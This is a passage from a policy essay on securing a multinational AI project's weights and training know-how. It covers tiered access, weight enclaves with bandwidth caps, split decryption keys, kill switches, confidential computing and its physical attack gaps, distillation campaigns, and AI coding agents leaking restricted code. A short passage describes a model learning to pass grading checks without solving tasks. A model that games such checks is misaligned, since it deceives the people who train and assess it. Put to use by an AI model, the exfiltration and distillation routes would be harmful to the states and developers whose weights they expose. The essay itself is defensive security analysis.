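|---|---|---|
| Work | Safety research such as interpretability, smaller models, new research directions, applications | Models that pass set danger thresholds, a unit that analyses AI threats, some defensive work such as cybersecurity and intelligence gathering |
| Attackers it should stop | Amateurs and most opportunistic professionals | Criminal groups and disloyal employees, and at best most routine operations by leading state agencies |
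| Who does the work | Mostly networks of universities, institutes and companies | In-house teams with very little outside collaboration |
| Member states with access | Full and partial members | Full members |

The founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area countries, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and have access to cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. Outside partners could take part in lower-tier programmes, depending on their clearance and how much the project trusted them. Juijn and colleagues suggest that countries applying for the upper tier might also have to meet standards on the rule of law and freedoms, and strict cybersecurity requirements.

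Inside the upper tier, the main restrictions depend on an employee's task. The project would store the weights centrally and decide which employees could access them. It would protect improvements in training methods similarly, and would occasionally test employees' integrity. Nationality matters indirectly, through which states are members. The project would still need a rule for someone like the engineer with two passports, if A were a full member and C only a partial one.

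The think tank cites CERN's own membership tiers as a precedent, but those tiers mostly affect a state's votes, its payments and its companies' chances of winning contracts. They did not prevent a physicist at an American university from being chosen to lead ATLAS. In the proposed AI project, a state's tier would determine whether it had access to the most important work.

The two reports are closest to CERN in having staff share information by default. A programme that hid information without a clear security reason could be shut down, whereas American officials deciding whether to mark a report NOFORN have the opposite incentive. The project's leadership would assign each programme to a tier after a three-month trial. Representatives of the member states would approve the general security rules but stay out of daily decisions.

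The security tiers would give the models too little protection at first. According to the paper, a project costing billions is likely to attract attacks up to the level of leading state agencies' routine operations. Yet the protection it lists as an immediate priority for the models is designed to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have its best opportunity in the early years.

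The other problem concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. This work requires the model's weights, or at least recordings of its internal activity. The plan puts interpretability in the open tier and the most dangerous models in the closed one. Researchers in the open tier could study smaller models, but they could not directly check whether their findings held for the most dangerous ones.

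### Other joint projects

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) names CERN as one of several precedents for a partnership of "AI bridge powers". These are countries with considerable AI talent and computing that cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. Members would regularly share research findings, and countries could join at different levels, "taking into account national security risks".

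The Blueprint has no rules for which employees may see the weights or the training code. It even leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. "Shared among members" could mean that three governments each receive a report, or that all 300 engineers can read the work behind it. These two arrangements would carry very different risks of a leak.

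The partnership would also do two things that Article II of CERN's Convention forbids. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among its benefits, and they want the founding agreement to cover jointly developed industrial secrets, because AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents.

One technique they mention, *federated learning*, looks a little like Article III. Computing centres in several countries train one model together while each keeps its own data. France and Britain are already working on this. A state could contribute without handing over sensitive records, just as a CERN member can cooperate without revealing its secrets. But in the usual form of the technique, each centre trains its own copy of the model and sends back the changes, so every centre has the weights.

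In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) look for lessons in biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle viruses such as Ebola. These laboratories suggest a different division from CERN's between what is shared and what is restricted. Their scientists publish a great deal about a virus, but the virus itself is kept locked up, and access to it depends mainly on training and task. Nationality can still matter, since US law bars nationals of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism from working with the most dangerous pathogens unless they have a green card.

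Membership tiers would be hardest to apply in a project between rivals. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should together back the world's best AI laboratory. The European plan would try to keep sensitive technology from geopolitical competitors, so China could expect partial membership at most and would have little reason to pay for half of a laboratory on those terms. Forethought's 2026 proposal takes Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as its model instead of CERN.

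### Should all the staff see everything?

There is a reasonable case for giving all 300 people in the three-state project the same access, which would be more open than any tiered plan. They would work faster because they could find what they needed without asking permission, and researchers would prefer an open laboratory. The member states would trust one another more, and people from B and C would not have to wonder what A's people were hiding.

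The strongest argument for openness is speed, at least for training code. The Los Alamos colloquium helped people from different divisions solve problems together, and the World Wide Web began at CERN in 1989 because physicists needed to share information across borders. An engineer looking for the cause of a failed training run may well need code from another team. But few jobs in an AI laboratory require direct access to the weights, so giving everyone that access would save little time.

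Openness might attract researchers to a joint AI project, but perhaps not the kind of openness such a project can offer. Abecassis and colleagues believe that many leading researchers dislike the secrecy of AI companies and would join a more transparent project. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. At CERN, however, a young physicist can publish papers and show them to the next employer. An engineer who can read the code of all twelve teams but may not publish any of it has no such advantage over an engineer at a company. Letting people publish basic research would help their careers more than letting them read everything inside the project. Juijn and colleagues budget an average of €500,000 a year per staff member, so they presumably expect to compete on pay as well.

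The trust between governments at CERN is harder to reproduce in an AI project because CERN is also open to outsiders. A government that doubts what its partners are doing can read the published results and have its own physicists analyse the data. An AI project that shared everything with its staff and nothing with outsiders would be more like Los Alamos, a closed site where many people knew a great deal. The risk of a leak would grow with the number of staff. If each of 3,000 staff had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95%.

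Full access would still remove some grounds for suspicion. If engineers from B and C could read everything, they would find it much easier to notice A using its half of the computers for something else. But they would learn little about a secret programme in one of A's own ministries. CERN's openness had the same limit, since decades of shared physics in Geneva did not settle the argument about what Russian institutes were doing for the military at home.

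Of CERN's practices, the delay before publication might suit training code best. If methods kept improving as quickly as they did between 2012 and 2023, a five-year-old training recipe would need about 180 times as much computing as a current one for the same result. Competitors would gain little from it, and the engineers who wrote it could take public credit. Weights do not go out of date in the same way, because a five-year-old model keeps all the abilities it had when its training ended, including any ability to help with a weapon.

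## Dividing control of the model's weights among states

Weights do not go out of date as training code does, but they are easier to guard. As RAND points out, a developer can keep weights on secured central servers but cannot do the same with methods that staff carry in their heads. Member states can therefore share control of the weights even if no staff member ever reads them.

### Four powers over the weights

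An engineer with "access to the weights" may have any of four powers.

| Power | What it allows | Who needs it in the 300-person project |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Taking the file to another computer | The six people who look after the stored weights, for backups and moves between data centres |
| Running | Asking the model questions and reading its answers | Nearly everyone |
| Changing | Training the model further, or removing a safeguard | The teams that train it |
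| Studying the inside | Recording what happens in the network while it produces an answer | Interpretability researchers, and some engineers looking for faults |

Someone who can copy the weights gets the other three powers too, because they can run, retrain and study the copy on their own computers. If the project sets up its computers carefully, it can grant those three powers without also granting the power to copy.

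The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, has published a plan for this, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL5 is security level 5, the highest of five in RAND's 2024 report, at which a developer could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The plan would keep the weights in a *weight enclave*, an isolated group of computers inside a single building. Every system that uses the weights directly, whether for training, answering questions or interpretability, would be in the enclave. An engineer could change the model without opening the file of weights. She would write a program on a computer outside the enclave, and the program could run inside only after it had been tested and cryptographically signed.

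Her program might contain hidden instructions to send the weights out piece by piece, so the plan physically limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open, but at 10,000 bytes per second, for example, a thief using the whole connection would need more than three years to get a one-terabyte file out. Shared among 300 people, the same connection would give each of them five or six words per second, a little faster than most people read. It would be much too slow for AI agents that exchange long texts all day. The project could move some of those agents into the enclave, or strip the model's working notes from its answers before they leave.

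The plan also requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights. At the illustrative rate of one leak per thousand people a year, the chance that at least one of the project's six custodians (two each from A, B and C) leaks in a given year is 0.6%. The chance that at least two do is about 0.0015%, provided they act independently. They would not be independent if B's government instructed both of its citizens, so the project should require the two people authorising an operation to come from different states. B would then have to recruit a foreigner as well, and nobody would be excluded from the job because of their nationality.

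Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens as an open question. If A were the United States, the project would have to resolve this question before appointing four of its six custodians.

Leading developers do not yet protect their weights this well. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and says they must start now because secure buildings and chips take years to plan. A joint project that hired one of today's companies to build its model would start with that company's security weaknesses.

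### Splitting a key

Two custodians can still obey one government if the host state replaces them both. *Threshold control* makes this harder by splitting a key so that a set number of holders must act together to use it. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

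Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of the states A, B and C should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping the remainder. Each state gets one point on the line:

- A gets f(1) = 10.
- B gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
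- C gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

If A and B combine their shares, the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. B and C find a change of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. A and C are two steps apart, and their change is 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, so each step is 3 and they also get 7.

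On its own, A knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A slope of 10 would fit if the secret were 0, a slope of 9 would fit if it were 1, and so on for all eleven possibilities. A's share therefore does not rule out any value of the secret, and more computing power would not help. To require three holders, the scheme uses a curve with an x² term instead of a line, and each additional holder required adds another power of x.

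Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting the weights would give every state a file of a terabyte or more. In practice, the project would encrypt the weights and split the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The calculation is the same, but it uses a prime number of about 78 digits instead of the number 11.

With a two-of-three key, a custodian from C who stole the encrypted file and C's share could not decrypt it. A could not defect by unlocking the stored weights alone, either. But A and B could unlock them together against C's wishes, which would worry C if they were allies. Requiring all three shares would give C a veto, but it would also let C lock the others out, and losing a single share would make the file permanently useless.

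The scheme protects the weights only if nobody has already copied them. During training, they are stored unencrypted, or at least in a form the chips can read, in some state's data centre. If A saved a copy then, splitting the key afterwards would not stop A from using it.

### Six of nine founders

In January 2026, Forethought proposed dividing control of the weights among the nine founding members of a joint project: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Each founder would hold part of what is needed to decrypt the weights, and decryption would require two thirds of the founders to agree. *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with footnotes, suggests using Shamir's method or something similar.

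Any six founders could therefore unlock the weights, and any four could prevent it. The Five Eyes would need at least one of the four chip countries to unlock them, while the chip countries together could block everyone else. The United States would need three partners to block and five to unlock.

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and other countries and companies the rest. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Companies would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% available to new members, and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds, and only the six-founder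 requirement would prevent it from making major decisions alone.

The United States could veto any major decision, but it could not stop six other founders from using the key. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. If six allies had the encrypted file, they could open it even after losing the vote. This might be a useful safeguard if the United States had seized its data centres, but American negotiators would surely notice it.

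Forethought took the voting system from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

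Intelsat shows that a dominant country may accept limits on its votes, but it is weaker evidence that the country would keep to them when it had much to gain by breaking them. The Americans could not run a global satellite network without other countries' consent because it needed ground stations abroad, whereas a finished AI model can work within one country. The allies in Forethought's plan would have more leverage earlier, while the project still needed their chips and engineers.

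The founders would also have to decide how often to use their shares of the key. A large data centre reloads the weights whenever machines fail or a new version arrives. The model would often be unavailable if six governments had to approve every reload, but if they approved once and left the key in the data centre, the host state could try to take the key. Permission that expired each week would be a reasonable compromise, but only if the host could not get the key out of the machines in the meantime.

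### Kill switches

Forethought's other guard against an American takeover is a kill switch that every founder's leaders could use. The proposal does not specify how many founders would have to agree to use it. If one were enough, an ally that discovered a breach could act at once, but so could an ally that was mistaken or angry about a trade dispute. If each of the nine founders had a 2% chance per year of stopping the data centres without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 17% a year. If two founders had to act together, it would be about 1%, but the ally that discovered the breach would have to convince another in time.

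Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse such switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and could destroy its own at any time. An ally could easily destroy GPUs on its own territory, but the American half would keep running. To destroy GPUs in the United States, it would have to rely on equipment inside an American building.

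An ordinary switch has the same weakness, since a host state planning to seize the model could first cut the cable carrying the shutdown signal. Engineers could instead design the machines to stop unless they regularly receive permission from abroad. Cutting the cable would then shut them down, so the host would have to tamper with the machines themselves to keep them running. Stopping a data centre would still do nothing about copies the host had already made.

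### A running model in the host state's building

With present methods, chips must decrypt a model's weights to compute with them at a useful speed. If the model runs in state A, its weights are therefore readable somewhere inside a building that A controls, and A's police can enter that building even if the treaty forbids it.

*Confidential computing* is the main technical answer. It keeps data encrypted almost everywhere in a machine and locks out the people who operate it. The states could combine it with a split key as follows:

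1. The machine in A starts in a protected mode, and its hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in. This proof is called *attestation*.
3. B and C check the signature from their own capitals. They send their shares only if the machine is running the program that all three states agreed on.
4. The protected part of the machine assembles the key and decrypts the weights, out of reach of the data centre's operators.

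Confidential computing no longer slows the work much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight recent NVIDIA chips. The protection slowed the model's answers by about 1–3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30–40% when they had not. It slowed training by 10–13%, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not measure traffic between machines, which matters for a training run on thousands of them. They also assumed the protection was secure and tested only its effect on speed.

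According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's previous-generation GPU, the H100, did not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, but the next generation encrypts both.

However, the technology mainly protects a customer from a cloud company or a hacker who has broken into its systems. Its designers do not promise to stop a government with a laboratory and months to work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about large models, also excludes attackers who tap the memory connections or swap one GPU for another. A could try all of these attacks in its own data centre.

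The signatures are another difficulty, because B and C would be trusting keys that the manufacturers built into the chips. In the system Asad and Grunseid tested, the manufacturers were Intel and NVIDIA, both American. If A were the United States, it might be able to order one of them to sign false fingerprints or supply chips with a backdoor. B and C would have no such power unless they made some of the hardware.

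Thiergart and colleagues find further gaps. NVIDIA's current GPUs rely on the machine's main processor to keep others out of their memory, whereas the researchers want the GPU to do this itself. Current hardware also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights. The researchers want chips with tamper protection around the parts where data is unencrypted, but designers have to include this before manufacturing begins, and the task force does not know whether such chips will be available in time.

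Confidential computing can do much to prevent leaks today, because a technician with a valid pass to A's data centre still cannot read the weights. If A defects, it probably gives B and C some time to respond. They would notice if the machines stopped sending valid proofs, and could withhold the next week's permission while A's engineers were still working on the chips. Staff from B and C could also watch the building, though this raises the separate problem of inspecting another state's data centre.

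### A copy for each state, or queries only

The states could instead accept that whoever controls the data centre controls the model, and give each state its own data centre with a copy of the weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes this as one of two ways to share a finished model within an alliance led by the United States. The project would securely transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state. The licensee could fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and sell access to it in that state. Users would get faster answers from a data centre nearby.

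Belfield compares the project to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international inspection. An inspectorate would check that licensees did not copy the weights or train the model to do something dangerous. But power stations receive low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich much further for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh it to see whether any is missing. A licensee would receive the complete model, and copying it would leave the original file unchanged.

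This design carries the highest risk of leaks. If each of the three sites needed six custodians, the chance that at least one of the eighteen would leak the weights in a given year would be 1.8% instead of 0.6%, and a foreign intelligence service could target the site with the worst security. Every member could also defect easily. B, for example, could retrain its copy for military use without asking anyone. But A could no longer cut B and C off from the version they already had by closing its data centres. Belfield would put the project's own computers in the United States, under American security, so the next version would still come from there.

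In Belfield's other option, everyone sends queries to a model that the project runs centrally. Only one site then holds the weights, and neither B nor C can copy or retrain them. If the machines used confidential computing, A's operators could not easily read B's and C's queries.

But answers also carry information about the model. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, over millions of exchanges, which considerably shortened the development of their own models. They had to use intermediaries to get around the American companies'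 restrictions. A member state wouldn't need intermediaries because it would have a legitimate account, and a few million extra questions might not stand out if its hospitals and businesses used the model every day.

Queries can sometimes reveal actual weights too. AI Frontiers reports that researchers extracted parts of an OpenAI model this way. Sella Nevo of RAND told the publication in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Queries still reveal much less than a copy of the file, because distillation gives the thief an imitation that may lack some of the original's abilities.

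Queries alone would do almost nothing to stop A from defecting. Suppose A has made no copies of the weights and suddenly seizes every data centre on its territory.

| Design | What A has the next morning | What B and C have |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in storage, with a two-of-three key | An encrypted file and one share | Two shares, which are enough to unlock any encrypted copy they kept |
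| The same key, with the model running in A on ordinary chips | A working model | The same |
| The same key, with the model running in A under confidential computing | A working model until its permission expires, and the weights if a physical attack succeeds | The same |
| A licensed copy in each state | A working model | A working model each |
| Queries only, answered from A | A working model | Nothing |

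Close allies might reasonably choose licensed copies, since they have less to fear from one another's use of the model than from dependence on A. Belfield would not invite adversaries into the project because of the risk of espionage. If rivals built a model together, they would probably want encrypted copies in all three states and a two-of-three key. An encrypted copy is of little use to a thief without the key, and storing a few terabytes is cheap. If A seized its data centres, B and C could combine their shares of the key and run the model on the half of the computers outside A. They could also do so when A had done nothing wrong, and A would have to accept that before agreeing to host.

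## Dividing training code and know-how

B and C could keep using the old model after a break with A, but to train the next one they would need the training code and people who understand it.

### Know-how that leaves with its owner

Under a data limit of 10,000 bytes per second, stealing the weights would take more than three years, but stealing a code base of 100,000 lines at 40 bytes a line would take less than seven minutes. A one-sentence description of the code's most important idea would take about a fiftieth of a second to send, and an engineer who remembers it can carry it out of the project without sending any data.

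The code also leaves out much of what engineers know. Some of this is *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people have never written down and sometimes could not. An engineer who has watched twenty training runs fail may recognise from the shape of a graph that the next one is about to fail. She also remembers which promising ideas her team tried and dropped. Knowing about those ideas could save a rival months of work, but the finished code contains only the ones that succeeded.

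Tacit knowledge gives the project some protection against hackers, because a hacker who copies the code gets thousands of settings without the reasons for them and may struggle to adapt them to different chips or a larger model. It gives very little protection against a member state that recalls the engineers who are its citizens, because they can explain the reasons and fix what breaks.

The project could pay leavers to wait before they join another AI programme. At the 2012–2023 rate, their methods would fall a factor of four behind in sixteen months. Paying for a wait of that length would cost about €670,000 per person at the European plan's average of €500,000 a year. This would work better against a rival company than against a government, since C's officials could talk to the leavers while they waited. Stricter isolation would put people off. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI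 Frontiers that top engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would go to work at a startup instead.

### Splitting the training pipeline

The project can also limit how much of the training recipe each person learns. Developers make a model in stages, so the project could divide its 300 staff by stage.

| Stage | Staff | What they do | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 50 | Collect, filter and mix text, code and images | The finished data, and a description of its sources |
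| Pre-training | 75 | Train a new network to predict the next piece of text | A model, the layout of its network, and the program that cuts text into pieces for it |
| Reinforcement learning | 75 | Set the model tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well | An improved model, and a list of the kinds of task it practised |
| Evaluation | 50 | Test what the model can do and how it fails | Test results, and advice on whether to release the model |
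| Serving | 50 | Run the finished model for its users | Reports of faults |

A lone leaker in the data teams could then describe how the project filters text, but not how it does reinforcement learning. If one person in a thousand leaked information each year, the chance that someone would leak the reinforcement learning methods in a given year would be about 7%, compared with 26% if all 300 people knew them.

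The difficulty is at the handovers, where neither side may notice a fault. For example, a model trains on text that a program has cut into pieces in a particular way. If the serving teams use a slightly different version of that program, the model receives text cut differently from the text it trained on. It still runs, but its answers get somewhat worse. The pre-training teams' tests still pass, and the serving teams don't notice the drop because they have never seen how good the answers should be.

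Dividing access causes a similar problem for evaluation. A model trained on the test questions will score too well, so somebody has to compare the questions with the training data. Nobody can do this if the data teams may not see the questions and the evaluation teams may not see the data. The two groups could run every short passage through a one-way function, which turns text into a code that is hard to reverse, and compare only the codes. This finds exact copies but misses rephrased or translated questions.

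Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to separate. Suppose a program grades software the model writes by running checks, and the model learns to pass them without solving the task. The score rises, as the reinforcement learning teams want, and evaluation may miss the problem if its tests use similar checks. A person who could read both the grading program and the model's working might notice within an hour. The stage also needs serving software, because the model must produce millions of attempts to learn from. Small numerical differences between the serving software and the training software can destabilise training, and an engineer may need to read both to find the cause.

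The project could let a few people see every stage, much as Compton suggested for the Manhattan Project. Six such integrators, two from each state, would catch many of these faults. Two citizens of each state would then know the whole training recipe, but B already has people in every team who could reconstruct it by combining what they know.

The states could also divide the stages among themselves, with A responsible for pre-training, B for data and C for reinforcement learning. Each would then need the others to make the next model, at least until it had developed the missing methods itself. But if a model turned out badly, A could blame B's data without being able to inspect it, and an ordinary fault could become a diplomatic dispute.

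### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

Three European governments have protected shared industrial know-how for more than fifty years. In March 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Many machines in sequence can make fuel for power stations, and the same technology can make material for bombs. The joint company, Urenco, has plants at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. It had nearly 30% of the world market by 2012, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*

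The founding states combined their centrifuge research. *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1970), the treaty as published in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, gives the joint enterprise ownership of inventions from the joint research. A group with one member from each state compared how much each state's earlier inventions had contributed to the first joint design, and set a royalty. A state that wants to start its own new centrifuge research for commercial use must first offer the programme to the enterprise, which has four months to accept it.

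A joint AI project could adopt the last rule to discourage C from using returning engineers in a competing programme. C would then have to announce the programme or break the treaty by hiding it. The Almelo text refers only to commercial purposes, so the project's version would also need to cover military research.

France joined the collaboration in 2005 through the Treaty of Cardiff. The partners put centrifuge design, manufacture and research into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco and Areva, a French nuclear company, each own half of it, but they still compete to sell enrichment, as Areva explained when it announced the venture.

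ETC supplies centrifuges to plants in Europe and the United States as "black boxes", so the operators run the plant but, in principle, do not learn what is inside the machines. For this reason, Urenco was not worried about losing its technical lead to Areva, according to a trade report reprinted by Sortir du nucléaire, a French anti-nuclear network. At Areva's Tricastin plant, ETC's French subsidiary assembled the machines from parts made in Germany and the Netherlands, in a building Areva had handed over to it, Enerzine reported.

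The British government published the Treaty of Cardiff as *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007). Its rules combine task, employer and nationality:

| Person | May they see the centrifuge design? |
|---|---|
| French engineer at ETC, cleared and working on the design | Yes |
| French operator at Areva's plant | In principle, no |
| Dutch operator at Urenco's plant | In principle, no |
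| Investor who buys shares in ETC | Not because of the shares |
| Swiss engineer hired by ETC | Only if all four governments agree |

The last row applies to information classified Confidential or above. The treaty therefore uses nationality to separate the four member states from everyone else. Among the four, a French citizen's access depends mainly on whether she designs centrifuges or runs them. Hibbs and Rengifo add that the seal has "gray" areas. A few people at the US nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary have received some design information, because the regulator had to check that the plant was safe.

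The New Mexico plant opened in 2010. It has since become the first commercial plant in the United States to enrich uranium to 8.5%, according to WISE Uranium Project's *Urenco USA uranium enrichment plant (USA)*. The sealed design evidently has not stopped the plant from making a new product.

Operating data from the enrichment plant posed a more unusual problem. American law can classify such data as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secret, even when the machines are European, so Urenco's engineers might have been unable to read about faults in their own centrifuges. The 1992 Treaty of Washington, published in the Tractatenblad (1992), solved this by letting Urenco receive data that would not be new to it.

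A later treaty, for further American plants, repeats the procedure in more detail. The British government published it as *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012). It works as follows:

1. The Europeans write a guide to the data they expect, including normal ranges, extreme values and kinds of breakdown.
2. An American citizen approved by the regulator compares the plant's data with the guide before any of it goes to European nationals.
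3. If something falls outside the guide, the reviewer holds it back. The US government can then ask the Europeans to show that they already know such things, without telling them what the data are.
4. The regulator regularly audits a broad random sample of what has gone out.

The procedure even divides ETC's own staff by nationality. If data are new to Areva but not to Urenco, ETC may receive them but may not show them to its French employees. Areva had not yet built its American plant in 2013, so no one yet knew how well the procedure worked. According to the treaty, the review also has limits when European technicians are on site, since they can see for themselves how the machines are running.

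Urenco's staff can run centrifuges for years without learning how they are designed. A joint AI project could similarly give its serving teams only encrypted weights and finished software, much as the United States kept the F-35's source code from its partners. But improving a centrifuge requires knowing its design, so ETC's designers still have to see everything, and in an AI project the designers are most of the staff. This approach would limit what the 50 people in serving, or a member state that only hosts a data centre, could learn, but it would do little about the 200 or so people who need to read and change training code.

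### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got the design another way. In 1972 he joined FDO, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. According to a summary of a British archive file, *Part 1* (2021), he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to make at Almelo. He also spent several days in part of the site called the "brain box", and somebody saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

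Khan's managers moved him off centrifuge work after concerns about him emerged in 1975, and he returned to Pakistan that year. It later came out that he had asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings. From Pakistan he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, sometimes through intermediaries, which suggests that the documents alone were not enough. Tam Dalyell, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that the theory of nuclear explosions was widely known. According to Hansard (1979), the official record, he thought Khan's value to Pakistan lay in the "nuts and bolts" of metallurgy and engineering, and perhaps most of all in knowing which companies sold the parts.

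A secret Dutch report concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, according to an excerpt published by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a website on Dutch nuclear history. The more cautious public version, quoted in the website's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, said investigators could not prove that he had deliberately taken secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) recounts that Khan admitted in 2004 to selling enrichment technology to other countries. Hibbs and Rengifo name Libya and Iran among the countries that used it.

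Urenco already had a nationality rule that should have stopped Khan. The junior energy minister Norman Lamont told the Commons that nationals of any fourth country needed the express agreement of a committee of the three governments before they could see confidential information. Nobody asked the committee about Khan or told it when he left for Pakistan.

The rule's breadth would have mattered, because a list of hostile countries might well have missed Khan. According to *Part 1*, governments may not have regarded Pakistan as a proliferation risk in the mid-1970s. The archive file also contains no sign that Khan joined FDO to spy. He may have changed his mind when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late for a check at hiring to detect it. The Dutch had also designed their vetting to protect classified documents in general, and it was poorly suited to finding people who might help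 another country build a bomb.

Need-to-know rules would also have stopped him. His work on metals did not require the whole German design, which he saw because somebody needed a translator. The later seals on finished centrifuges would have made no difference, since he was reading the documents people used to build them.

The three governments wrote the security rules together but left each state to enforce them at home. As a result, a Dutch failure exposed a German design, and Britain didn't learn the full facts until 1979. Dalyell argued that an earlier warning might have led Britain to question why Pakistan wanted inverters, electrical devices that can drive centrifuges. Britain restricted inverter exports from November 1978, but Pakistan had already bought some.

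Khan's case is a reason for a joint AI project to be strict about citizens of non-member states, including those who work for contractors. It is much less relevant to whether A should close the training code to citizens of B and C, because Khan came from outside the partnership, and separating Urenco's Dutch and German engineers would not have caught him.

### AI systems as readers of the code

An AI coding agent is in much the same position as Khan was as a translator, because it reads whatever its users need help with. At the leading laboratories it also writes most of the code. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by the company's model Claude. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon said he no longer wrote code himself.

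Company-wide figures are a little lower. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to an Anthropic paper published in June and summarised in VibecodedThis's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes Over 80% of Its Own Production Code*. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, though he may have been counting different code. A Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes before engineers add them, according to AI Brief (2026).

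An agent that writes and reviews code for all twelve teams has to read code from each of them. An engineer in serving could ask it, without any bad intent, why the model behaves oddly on long documents, and the answer might explain a reinforcement learning method that she has no permission to read about. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with wide permissions uses them on behalf of a user who has narrower ones.

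Checking the user's permissions when a coding agent opens a file would prevent the simplest leaks. But the agent may keep notes from an earlier task for another team, or copy a restricted method into code that anyone can read. If the project trains a model on its own code base, the model may also repeat parts of that code without opening any file. To prevent this, the project would have to keep restricted code out of the training data, or train a separate coding model for each compartment. It should be especially careful with the model it gives to member states, whose ordinary users might otherwise be able to get the training recipe by asking for it.

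The logs of prompts and answers that Just Security recommends could deter misuse and provide evidence if a company had to report a violation, but only if someone examines them. Suppose the 300 staff send 30,000 requests a day and reviewers read a random 1% of the answers. If an employee needed 1,000 answers to copy a large body of code, the reviewers would almost certainly read at least one of them. If an employee learned a key method in ten answers, there would be about a 90% chance that the reviewers read none of them. Because a few answers can convey know-how, the project would need to check answers automatically before releasing them.

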